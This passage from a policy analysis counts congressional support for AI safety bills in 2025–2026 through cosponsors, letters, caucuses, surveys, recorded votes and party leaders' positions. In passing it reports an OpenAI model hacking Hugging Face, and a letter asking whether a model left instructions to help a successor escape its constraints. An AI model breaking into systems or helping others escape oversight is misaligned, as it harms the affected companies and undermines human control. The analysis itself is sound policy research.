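For the other bills, naming the authors is easier than counting all the supporters. In mid-September, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) named only Lieu and Moran as the members behind the AI Kill Switch Act. It also described the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, had announced on 9 September but not yet introduced. Their bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines for tracking AI agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do.

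The number of bills overstates how many members are behind them. Six representatives (Obernolte, Trahan, Lieu, Moran, Beyer and Jacobs) helped write most of the House proposals, seven in all. Between them they wrote the FRONTIER Act, the Kill Switch Act, the whistleblower bill and the American Leadership in AI Act, and Beyer and Jacobs wrote the SAFE AI outline with Maloy. Moran also introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act in late June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* reports that Beyer, Jacobs and Lawler wrote the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act. The Stop Rogue AI Act and the superintelligence ban came from other members.

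### What a signature proves

Political scientists have studied cosponsorship for decades, partly because members put a good deal of work into collecting names even though cosponsorship has no legal effect. In their 1996 article *Dynamics of Cosponsorship*, Daniel Kessler and Keith Krehbiel examined when members signed on to bills and concluded that the timing fitted signals to other members better than appeals to voters. Members cannot study every bill, so they look at who else has signed. If Kessler and Krehbiel are right, other Republicans probably learn more from the three Republican names on the FRONTIER Act than they would from ten extra Democratic names.

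Gregory Koger's 2003 article *Position Taking and Cosponsorship in the U.S. House* put more weight on the audience outside Congress. Cosponsoring a bill lets a member take a public position with very little effort and without waiting for leaders to schedule a vote. A short list of cosponsors therefore looks worse for the sponsors, because any member who saw a political gain in backing AI audits could easily have signed on, and few did. But the gain may have been small at that point, since a bill wins a member little credit with voters who have never heard of it.

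Cosponsors also sometimes vote against the bills they signed. William Bernhard and Tracy Sulkin found in a 2013 article, *Commitment and Consequences*, that members seldom do this, and that those who do have more trouble recruiting cosponsors for their own bills. A signature is therefore a fairly reliable promise to vote for a bill, as long as the bill stays the same.

The FRONTIER Act may change. Houchin and Franklin signed on to a bill with a ceiling on state rules, and Trahan's November outline would replace that ceiling with a floor. Both could vote against a bill based on that outline without breaking a promise. So the six names of 9 September do not show that six members support the version Democrats may bring forward in 2027.

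Members who have not cosponsored a bill may never have heard of it, be waiting for a committee to improve it, or oppose it. A cosponsor list therefore gives the minimum number of supporters, not an estimate of how a vote would go.

### Letters to leaders, companies and the president

In mid-September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" and that Congress could not put off legislating much longer, Solender reported. They wanted a vote on a bill they had written themselves, so the letter adds no one to the count of the bill's supporters.

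In a letter dated 15 September, Beyer and nine other House members asked Johnson and Jeffries to "immediately take up legislation" on AI oversight, security and transparency. FedScoop listed the signers as seven Democrats (Beyer, Trahan, Lieu, Jacobs, Gabe Amo of Rhode Island, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Veronica Escobar of Texas) and three Republicans (Obernolte, Franklin and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania). The signers complained that OpenAI took about a week to learn that its model had hacked Hugging Face, and argued that Congress could not rely on companies to test their own models and choose which incidents to disclose.

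The ten signers make up only 2.3% of the House, but the three Republicans among them took a political risk. They asked their own Speaker to act on AI just after he had signalled that he would not do so before the recess, and a day after Trump had called fears about AI a hoax. The Democrats' signatures also matter somewhat, because the letter went to their own leader, Jeffries, as well as to Johnson.

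ExecutiveGov reported that the ten members who signed the letter pressed for several bills. One was the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which would have the Federal Trade Commission set standards for what developers disclose about their training data and algorithms. Another was the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, which is about environmental effects rather than severe harm caused by frontier models. The letter therefore does not show that the ten agree on any one bill, and a member could sign such a letter without being ready to vote for mandatory audits or a federal shutdown power.

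Another group of House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until the House had passed AI safeguards. They acknowledged that they differed over what those safeguards should be, writing that people might reasonably disagree about how to regulate AI but "we cannot disagree about the imperative for Congress to act". CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported the request on 14 September, seven weeks before the election. The signers risked little, because they were Democrats criticising a Republican Speaker during a campaign and could be confident that he would refuse. Many of them may have been sincere, but members who cared mainly about the election would also have had good reason to sign.

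More members signed the letters Casar sent on 10 August. He asked Johnson for public hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath, and he also wrote to the companies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that 29 members, led by Casar and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, signed the letter to OpenAI. They gave the company two weeks to reply and asked, among other things, whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints.

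The signers make up 6.7% of the House and about one in seven House Democrats. But they were asking for information, and a member can want to know what went wrong at OpenAI without having decided that a new law is needed. They also couldn't force an answer because, as Stanciuc pointed out, members of the minority party cannot call a hearing or issue a subpoena.

Twenty-nine was not an unusual number of signatures for a letter of this kind. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, a tracker by Hendrix and Jackson (2026), lists similar letters from that autumn. On 30 November, Casar and 36 other House Democrats asked federal agencies to investigate Google's plan to cut off its search engine for schools that disable AI for students. That month, 27 House Democrats also wrote to technology companies about their work for the Department of Homeland Security. The letter about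 models that had broken into another company's systems therefore drew about as many Democratic signatures as letters with other complaints about technology companies.

Some members wrote to the president instead of their leaders. On 24 September, while Trump was meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan group in the House, published a letter asking him to lead international work on AI safety standards. The letter came from the group's co-chairs, Fitzpatrick and New York Democrat Tom Suozzi, and its AI working group. They wanted the United States and China to coordinate on testing and incident reporting. This shows interest in AI safety in the political centre of the House, but the president could do what they asked without legislation.

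### The new caucuses

The broadest bipartisan list of names dates from after the election. On 19 November George Whitesides, a California Democrat, launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with Moran and Beyer. A caucus of this kind is a voluntary group of members with a shared interest, separate from the party caucuses that elect leaders. It cannot mark up a bill or send one to the floor.

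*Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026), an announcement from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, lists the three co-chairs and 26 other founding members. Of these 29 members, 21 are Democrats and eight are Republicans, or about 10% of House Democrats and 4% of House Republicans. Three of the eight Republicans represent Utah. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, considered the Republican presence notable because the White House has firmly opposed regulating AI.

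Lieu and Utah Republican Blake Moore, two of the caucus's 29 founders, are party leaders. Moore's colleagues elected him vice chair of the House Republican Conference for this Congress. Their involvement doesn't make the caucus a leadership project, but it is evidence against a simple split between members who want action and leaders who don't.

The founders plan to write safety bills, endorse existing bipartisan ones and arrange briefings after serious AI incidents. They also want to give members outside the relevant committees a way to take part. Joining does not commit anyone to a particular bill, and the founders disagree about some of them. Whitesides called the choice between doing nothing and banning AI altogether a false one. Casar and Khanna, who back the superintelligence ban, also joined, as did Obernolte.

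Solender reported in September that Subramanyam and Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, were founding a second new group, an Innovators Caucus for small AI businesses. Subramanyam joined both groups. He and Fry also wanted to start work on a federal framework for AI, but small companies may want such a framework mainly to avoid 50 sets of state rules, so membership in this caucus should not count as support for AI safety action, even though the caucus focuses on AI.

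The table compares the bills with the letters and the safety caucus. The figures for bills include the sponsor. "At least" means the figure for a bill includes only the members known to support it, so the full list may be longer.

| Bill or collective act | Date of count | Republicans | Democrats and independents | Total | Share of chamber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938, federal testing | 22 June 2026 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3% of the Senate |
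| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, Senate | September 2026 | – | At least 1 | At least 1 | At least 1% of the Senate |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, House | September 2026 | – | At least 2 | At least 2 | At least 0.5% of the House |
| H.R. 9925, FRONTIER Act | 9 September 2026 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1.4% of the House |
| H.R. 9917, AI Kill Switch Act | 16 September 2026 | At least 1 | At least 1 | At least 2 | At least 0.5% of the House |
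| H.R. 3460, AI Whistleblower Protection Act | 26 November 2026 | At least 1 | At least 1 | At least 2 | At least 0.5% of the House |
| Casar letter to OpenAI | 10 August 2026 | 0 | 29 | 29 | 6.7% of the House |
| Hawley-Blumenthal letter asking for a vote | Mid-September 2026 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2% of the Senate |
| Beyer letter to Johnson and Jeffries | 15 September 2026 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 2.3% of the House |
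| AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | 19 November 2026 | 8 | 21 | 29 | 6.7% of the House |

Adding up these totals would count some people three or four times. Four of the FRONTIER Act's six sponsors joined the caucus, as did six of the ten members who signed Beyer's letter. Together, the caucus, the Beyer letter and the known sponsors of House safety proposals include 35 different representatives, 23 Democrats and 12 Republicans.

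Counting the signers of Casar's letter to OpenAI would raise the total from 35 to at most 62, or 14% of the House, since two of the 29 signers, Casar and Matsui, are already included. The Democrats who wanted to delay the recess would add some more, but the total would still be far from a majority, and all the added members would be Democrats.

At least nine senators have written or sponsored an AI safety proposal, but they are spread over five different ones, and no more than three have publicly backed the same one. Hawley, Blumenthal and Blackburn support federal testing. Thune, the majority leader, and Klobuchar were writing a bill of their own, and WLRN listed Cruz, who chairs the committee that has S. 2938, alongside them. Sanders, Kennedy and Warner each have a separate proposal.

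### Surveys of Congress and counts of public statements

A confidential survey could in principle reach the members who have signed nothing, but there appears to be no good survey of what members of Congress think about severe AI risk. The closest substitutes are surveys of members' staff that covered different questions, and surveys that covered relevant questions but whose respondents mostly don't work in Congress.

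CNCT Capitol Pulse polled House and Senate aides and found that 57% preferred a "reasonable combination" of federal and state AI rules to a single federal mandate. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) presented this as a rare look at the views of the 12,000 aides on Capitol Hill. That figure counts all aides, not just those polled. The wording also favors the combination, since few people would reject an option described as reasonable.

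More importantly, the question was about who should regulate AI, so an aide who worries only about children using chatbots could give the same answer as one who worries about losing control of a frontier model. The result is more useful for the dispute over preemption, because it suggests that many of the people who draft bills would be comfortable with a federal law that left states some room to regulate, although aides do not always share their members' views.

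Penta Group ran a much larger survey, of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reported that 27% of them said AI informed their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. This finding is about how they use AI, and people who rely on a chatbot for research can still fear what future systems might do.

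The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, did ask about catastrophe in a survey of 111 national security practitioners and policymakers. A researcher who worked on the survey said that most respondents expected systems resembling artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, within a few years. According to *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, a sizable minority feared that AI would escape human control.

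This survey covers the right subject, but only 17% of its respondents, about 19 people, had ever worked in Congress or for one of its support agencies, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. 93% of respondents had already dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy, which is hardly typical of Congress. The institute's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) acknowledges support for the work from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. That is a reason to look closely at how the organisers found their respondents, though it does not make the answers wrong.

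Public statements are another way to find out what members think. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, used one AI model to search the web for every member of Congress's statements about AI. It used a second model to score each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about human extinction or a similar catastrophe, and how much they focused on competition with China. The post then compared the scores with a measure of each member's ideology.

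A search of members' public statements found few who had taken AGI seriously in public, and those who had did not lean towards either end of the political spectrum. It found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, according to the podcast version on LessWrong (Curated & Popular). These results fit a committed few better than a majority already calling for action. The lack of a political lean also suggests that the few are not a party faction, as does the mix of names on the bills.

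The scores for individual members are much less reliable. The author warned that summarising people's beliefs is subjective and noisy, and had relied on AI to write much of the code. A web search also finds more quotes from members who often speak to the press. The post dates from January 2026, six months before the Hugging Face breach, so a similar search at the end of the year might well find fewer silent members.

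ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, says that since mid-2025 it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff on the risk of extinction. That shows some willingness to listen, but the figure includes staff, so the number of members could be far below 100. People who attend a briefing may also leave unconvinced.

### Concern about AI and support for a bill

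Members who worry about AI have different concerns. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from the Office of Rep. Dave Min, describes a roundtable that a House Oversight subcommittee held with AI executives and academics in April 2026. One concern was that a model might keep military forces from using lethal force based on its own moral judgment. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who later became a founding member of the safety caucus, was troubled by the administration's use of AI in the war with Iran and by AI's energy use. If a survey had asked all of these members whether AI concerned them, nearly all would probably have said yes, but none of those worries leads directly to a vote for outside audits of frontier models.

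In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI could escape human control. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reported a broader response than earlier warnings had produced, including from lawmakers who rarely play a major part in debates about AI. Democrats led the response, and a smaller number of Republicans joined them. This is the best evidence that support extends beyond the bills' sponsors and cosponsors, but calling for new rules commits a member to much less than cosponsoring a bill does. That same month, Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found lawmakers "all over the map" on AI regulation, even within their own parties.

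Some members who are on none of these lists might also vote for a safety bill. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, neither sponsored the FRONTIER Act nor helped found the safety caucus. But on 8 October he said that developers should have to keep a kill switch, and that he opposed both inaction by Congress and a moratorium on development. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Lieu, who spoke at the same event, also ruled out slowing AI down. So both men might vote for a shutdown power but against the pause that Sanders and Casar want.

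Guthrie hoped that Congress could "get something done" in the lame-duck session. He chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, where the FRONTIER Act has been since July, and he can put it on the schedule himself.

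## Recorded votes on AI

Guthrie's committee approved a ten-year ban on state AI laws in May 2025. Seven weeks later the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The senators were not deciding whether developers should have to test their models, though opponents of later bans have cited the result as the settled view of Congress. The table lists seven roll calls from 2025 and 2026 that dealt at least partly with AI, none of them on a federal safety rule for frontier developers.

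| Date | Body | What members decided | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–14 May 2025 | House Energy and Commerce | Whether to take the ban out of the budget bill | 24 | 29 |
| 13–14 May 2025 | House Energy and Commerce | Whether to approve the part of the bill containing the ban | 29 | 24 |
| 22 May 2025 | House | Whether to pass the whole bill, with the ban | 215 | 214 |
| 1 July 2025 | Senate | Whether to take the ban out | 99 | 1 |
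| 1 July 2025 | Senate | Whether to pass the whole bill, without the ban | 51 | 50 |
| 3 July 2025 | House | Whether to accept the Senate's version | 218 | 214 |
| 9 November 2026 | Senate | Whether to advance a permitting bill with data centre provisions | 73 | 25 |

### The ban in the House budget bill

House Republicans put the ban in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's main package of tax and spending changes. It was a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority because debate is limited. The ban covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. It exempted laws that impose criminal penalties. The wording was so broad that the ban would have stopped states from enforcing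 rules on chatbots for children as well as on frontier models.

Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, tried to remove the ban during the markup, calling it an "unprecedented giveaway to Big Tech". Guthrie replied that Congress had to do its own bipartisan work on AI and create a single national standard, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025). Pallone's amendment lost by 24 votes to 29. The committee rejected two other Democratic amendments to the same part of the bill by the same count, and then Pallone's request to break until morning, as the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2025) records. The vote on the ban was therefore probably a party-line vote like the others, and is weak evidence of what individual Republicans thought of AI.

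The full House never voted on the ban separately. It passed the whole bill by 215 votes to 214, with one member voting present. Two Republicans and all 212 Democrats who voted opposed the bill, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of May 21, 2025* (2025). A Republican who disliked the ban could stop it only by voting against the party's entire tax and spending plan.

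At least one Republican who voted for the bill did not know the ban was in it. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia wrote on 3 June that she would have voted no if she had known, and would vote no when the bill came back unless the Senate removed the ban. She objected mainly on grounds of states' rights, but also said of AI that even experts "have no idea what it may be capable of", the Washington Examiner (2025) reported. Two days later, while chairing a House hearing on AI, she said she had thought she was voting on taxes, energy and border security, according to MeriTalk.

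If Greene had voted no and nobody else had changed sides, the bill would have failed by 214 votes to 215. Republican leaders would have had to respond, probably by finding another vote or dropping the ban.

Greene appears to be the only member who admitted to missing the AI clause. *After Muscling Their Bill Through House, Some Republicans Have Regrets*, an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, reports that Mike Flood, a Nebraska Republican, admitted at about the same time that he had missed a provision on judges' power to hold people in contempt. Greene never had to carry out her threat, because the Senate had removed the ban by the time the House voted again on 3 July.

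### How a divided Senate voted 99 to 1

The Senate's Byrd Rule keeps provisions that have little to do with spending or revenue out of reconciliation bills. To comply with it, Cruz replaced the ban the House had passed with a milder measure, a condition on federal money. The Senate text would only have kept states that regulated AI from drawing on a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025). But opponents warned that, under the bill's wording, states could also lose their share of a $42 billion programme to extend broadband, as Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reported.

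Republicans were already divided. The Texas Tribune (2025) named Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among the ban's most ardent opponents. In the last week of June, Blackburn explained her objections in a letter to Thune, which Hawley also signed. Democrats and the independents who caucus with them held 47 seats, so these four Republicans would have given them 51 votes, just enough to remove the ban.

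Cruz then reached a deal with Blackburn to shorten the ban from ten years to five and add more exemptions, according to Inside Privacy. By my count, opponents would have had only 50 votes without Blackburn, and an amendment fails on a tie.

Other Republicans may have been ready to vote with them, so the real margin is uncertain, but the deal could plausibly have saved some version of the ban.

The deal collapsed within days, after advocacy groups found what they called a loophole and Blackburn backed out. She said the new language could still let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). She and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, then offered an amendment to remove the ban. Its operative text, "Strike section 40012", put no federal rule in the ban's place.

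Cruz withdrew the compromise, urged his colleagues to remove the ban and voted to remove it himself. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it. Cruz said that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed with it, and that Trump had called it a terrific agreement, according to Virginia Business' *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. Cruz had an obvious interest in saying so, but his own vote shows that at least one of the 99 senators who voted to remove the ban still wanted to limit state AI laws. Others probably did too, but saw no point in voting to keep a ban that was going to fail.

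That result was unusual for the session. Senators voted on amendments for 27 hours, and Democratic proposals repeatedly lost 47 to 53, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025). The Senate then passed the bill 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie.

Thune, Barrasso and Schumer all voted with the majority, so the vote doesn't show how members differ from their leaders. It also doesn't show how a senator would vote on federal safety rules, because a senator who thinks states should regulate AI may want Congress to regulate it too, or to stay out of it. Blackburn and Paul both voted to protect state laws, but Blackburn cosponsored the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill eight months later, while Paul blocked Kennedy's kill switch bill in September 2026.

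Blackburn was also open to preemption in principle, but she said Congress couldn't block state laws until it had passed preemptive laws of its own, such as ones on children's online safety and privacy. This condition is some evidence of demand for federal action, but neither of her examples concerned severe harm from frontier models.

### The attempt to use the defence bill

Supporters of the ban next turned to the annual defence bill. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) reports that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 has been part of that bill. The version that became law in December 2025 ran to 1,259 pages and included a title on AI and other emerging technologies. Votes on the defence bill are poor evidence of what members think about AI, because a member who votes for the final text may be voting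 for military pay, shipbuilding or a base at home.

On 18 November 2025 Scalise said that Republicans were considering adding a ban on state AI laws to the defence bill. Common Dreams (2025) reported that Trump called for the same thing that day and suggested a separate bill as an alternative. Both chambers had already passed versions of the defence bill without such a ban. According to MacKenzie's *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, a post for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigned against the ban, Scalise's side had not published any text. Members therefore had to take a position without knowing how long the ban would last or which laws it would cover.

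Trahan complained about this secrecy at a committee hearing on chatbots that same day. She told Republicans to "say in public what you are pushing in private", and said that if the Speaker's office was discussing a ban, the committee should discuss it openly. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) voted by a supermajority to oppose any such language in the defence bill. It cited inaccurate facial recognition, deepfakes and chatbots that had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

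The largest protest came on 26 November, when 81 House Democrats led by Matsui wrote to Johnson, Thune, Jeffries and Schumer. Lieu, then vice chair of the Democratic caucus, signed the letter. All the signers except Eleanor Holmes Norton, the District of Columbia's delegate, could vote on the House floor. Those 80 voting members made up 18% of the House and more than a third of its Democrats. They were nearly three times as many as signed Casar's letter to OpenAI the following August.

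Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Doris Matsui (2025), has more to do with AI safety than the Senate debate did. California had enacted SB 53 in September, after the Senate vote, so a ban would now have threatened a state law written for frontier developers. The signers praised that law as a common-sense framework. They also complained that the federal government had not enacted, "or even seriously discuss[ed]", a comprehensive law on AI safety or accountability, and offered to work with the leaders on one. But they mostly listed other kinds of harm, such as scams, biased automated decisions and suicides linked to chatbots. Some of the 81 may have signed only because of those harms.

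Members who signed the letter could still support some forms of preemption. Trahan signed it, and seven months later she and Obernolte released a draft that would have preempted some state laws for three years. She could defend both positions because the letter objected to blocking state action without meaningful federal protections in place, and her draft would have created some.

Republican opposition probably mattered more to the outcome, because Republicans controlled both chambers. Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, a member of the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted a minimum national standard. She cited Tennessee's law protecting musicians' voices and likenesses, according to Semafor. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reported that Thune had called the proposal controversial and that several Republican governors and lawmakers also opposed it.

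On 2 December Scalise gave up on putting the ban on state AI laws in the defence bill. He said that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it but that Republicans were still looking at others, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). A letter dated the next day from the Office of Rep. Deborah Ross (2025), a North Carolina Democrat, shows that opponents were still worried. It urged Johnson and Jeffries to let the House consider bipartisan measures instead, but it was about the use of AI to harass and abuse women and girls.

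No roll call shows how many Republicans would have voted against the ban, but the episode is still better evidence of a gap between leaders and members than the 99 to 1 vote. The House majority leader and the president both wanted the ban, and they could not gather enough support for it in a Congress their own party controlled. However, the disagreement was about protecting state laws, and the members who resisted had an easier task than the sponsors of a safety bill, because they only had to withhold their support, while sponsors need a leader to schedule their bill.

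### Chip exports and data centres

The 2025 talks on the defence bill also ended without a measure to restrict sales of advanced chips to China and other rivals, Semafor noted, citing Bloomberg. The month the talks ended, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

A year later the idea had much stronger backing. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by 11 May. None had shipped by that date. Lau and colleagues reported that Nvidia had since halted its H200 shipments to China. Members of both parties were also angry about the department's handling of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer that department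 agents had investigated for suspected smuggling.

Supporters wanted to attach chip limits to the defence bill for fiscal 2027, and in November they circulated possible text drawn from four bills: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the BLADE Act. The revised AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese users from accessing them remotely. Johnson and Jeffries had endorsed the general idea, but as of 1 December no text had been chosen.

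The two endorsements show that leaders of both parties will back a restriction on a powerful AI company when they see it as a matter of national security, although chip limits are not AI safety measures. If the limits go into the defence bill during final negotiations, members may never vote on them separately.

The voting record on data centres is clearer. On 9 November 2026, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, and other senators had introduced in September. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill would change the federal permitting process and have the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission protect electricity customers from costs that data centres create. The Senate still had to consider amendments and vote on final passage.

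Neither party had close to 73 senators, so the vote had substantial support from both. But a senator could vote yes to get faster permits or lower electricity bills without having any view on frontier models. The vote is better evidence that the Senate can find floor time, since it took up a bill less than three months old during the lame-duck session. That makes lack of time a weaker explanation for inaction on AI safety, at least for bills with 60 votes.

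### No known floor vote on a frontier safety bill

None of the main frontier safety bills appears to have had a recorded floor vote in either chamber by 1 December 2026. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act were still in House committees, and in September Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking for a vote on their testing bill.

Kennedy's request to pass his AI Emergency Button Act came closest to a floor decision. Paul's objection ended the matter without a roll call, so there is no list of supporters. The other senators' silence does not mean they agreed with Kennedy, because a senator who disliked the bill had no need to speak once Paul had objected.

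The two bills went without votes for different reasons. The FRONTIER Act was new and still gaining support. Crowell & Moring counted 11 cosponsors on 18 November, up from five in early September. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill had been before the Senate for 14 months, so newness cannot explain its delay. Its committee may have been unwilling to take it up, or too few senators may have supported it.

Neither bill had left its committee, so Johnson and Thune are not solely responsible for the lack of floor votes. A markup of the FRONTIER Act would put members of both parties on record without using floor time.

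## What party leaders have said and done

Party leaders had no common position on AI safety in 2026, even within one party. Johnson argued in September that AI companies could regulate themselves, while Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was writing a bill that could send government auditors to test their products. Jeffries called for immediate action the same week, but on 3 December IBTimes UK's *Jeffries Sets Out Democrats' First Priorities as They Prepare to Take Control* (2026) did not list AI among the first priorities for his speakership.

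The table classifies each leader by what they had said and done about federal safety rules for frontier AI developers up to 4 December 2026. Several leaders have two labels because their statements and actions conflict or because they changed position during the year.

| Leader and post | Conduct | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, president | Opposition, then conditional openness | Called fears about AI a hoax in September; said in November that he didn't mind guardrails |
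| Johnson, Speaker | Opposition in words, delay in practice | Said companies could regulate themselves; brought no safety bill to the floor |
| Scalise, House majority leader | Delay | Left AI legislation to a committee; wanted to block state AI laws |
| Moore, vice chair of the House Republican Conference | Support in principle | Helped found the AI safety caucus |
| Thune, Senate majority leader | Support, then delay | Negotiated his own bill, which stalled |
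| Barrasso, Senate majority whip | Delay | Saw no bill ready for a vote |
| Jeffries, House minority leader | Support in words, delay in priorities | Called for immediate action; put other subjects first for January |
| Lieu, vice chair and then chair-elect of the House Democratic Caucus | Support | Co-wrote the Kill Switch Act, but helped reject another bipartisan draft |
| Schumer, Senate minority leader | General support, silence on specific bills | Promised an AI agenda for January |

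### The roadmap and the task force

Schumer had tried to lead on AI before. In 2023, as majority leader, he formed a bipartisan working group and held a series of forums with technology leaders from across the country. In 2024 the group published a report, usually called the roadmap, which recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years to develop AI and put safeguards around it, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, an Associated Press report. Congress passed no law regulating frontier developers afterwards. In November 2026 John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, complained that there had been too little progress in the three years since the group began. "There's a perception that we haven't done anything," he said.

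Schumer controlled the Senate floor until January 2025, so Republican leaders are not responsible for all of that delay. During that Congress, Roll Call noted, Thune and Klobuchar got an earlier bill on AI innovation and accountability through committee, but it did not become law. In Schumer's defence, Republicans held the House, and he would have needed votes from some Republican senators to end debate. A bipartisan working group was a sensible way to look for those votes.

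A bipartisan House task force on AI published a report in 2024, but leaders of both parties showed little interest in it, according to WYSO. Republicans, who already held the House, took control of the Senate in January 2025. Their leaders called AI a priority but concentrated on innovation and made no major push for safeguards.

### Johnson and Scalise

Johnson was more open to legislation in June 2026 than in September. He committed to very little in June, but he did not rule out a bill. That month he met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was on Capitol Hill to promote the company's plan for federal oversight. Johnson indicated that Obernolte and Trahan's work would be part of a wider discussion, which he promised to coordinate with Trump, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*.

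By 15 September he was arguing against government involvement. He accepted that AI was serious and that developers had to proceed safely, but said warnings about AI wiping out humanity were overstated. He said of the companies, "They don't need the government to tell them to slow it down."

Johnson offered a meeting instead of a vote, saying that he and Trump were "summoning" AI executives to the White House, possibly within a week. Later that month, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. It left room for future regulation but relied largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would make outside audits mandatory and penalize companies that refuse them.

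There is a reasonable case for what Johnson did. A federal slowdown would bind American developers but not Chinese ones, so the United States could lose its lead without making the world safer. An executive who thinks development is going too fast can slow down his own company without waiting for Congress. Johnson also had reason to expect a veto, and the election was only seven weeks away.

A company that slows down alone may lose customers to a rival, which is a good reason to want a rule that applies to everyone. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, were calling for more government oversight that week, according to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026). The argument about China is also much weaker against audits and incident reports than against a moratorium, because companies can keep developing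 models while they comply.

In June, after Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, Scalise said he would look to Guthrie and the Energy and Commerce Committee for AI legislation rather than to Obernolte. Roll Call reported that he supported preemption but did not say how long it should last or which state laws it should cover. He also said he was against "any form of preventing innovation in America", which suggests he would resist a bill he thought would slow developers.

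Majority leaders normally rely on the committee with jurisdiction, with good reason, since its chair has the staff to work through a long bill and can find out in a markup whether the votes exist. Guthrie later said that developers should have to keep a kill switch, so sending the subject to him did not rule out legislation. But in November 2025 Scalise had looked at putting a ban on state AI laws into the defence bill, and Trahan complained that Guthrie's committee should be discussing it openly. Scalise does not seem to have looked for a similar shortcut for safety rules.

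### Thune's bill and the stalled Senate talks

Thune went further than any other Republican leader in Congress by helping to negotiate a bill. He worked with Klobuchar and with Cruz, whose committee would have to approve it. The negotiators had not published the text by mid-September, but a Senate aide and a lobbyist described parts of it to Reuters.

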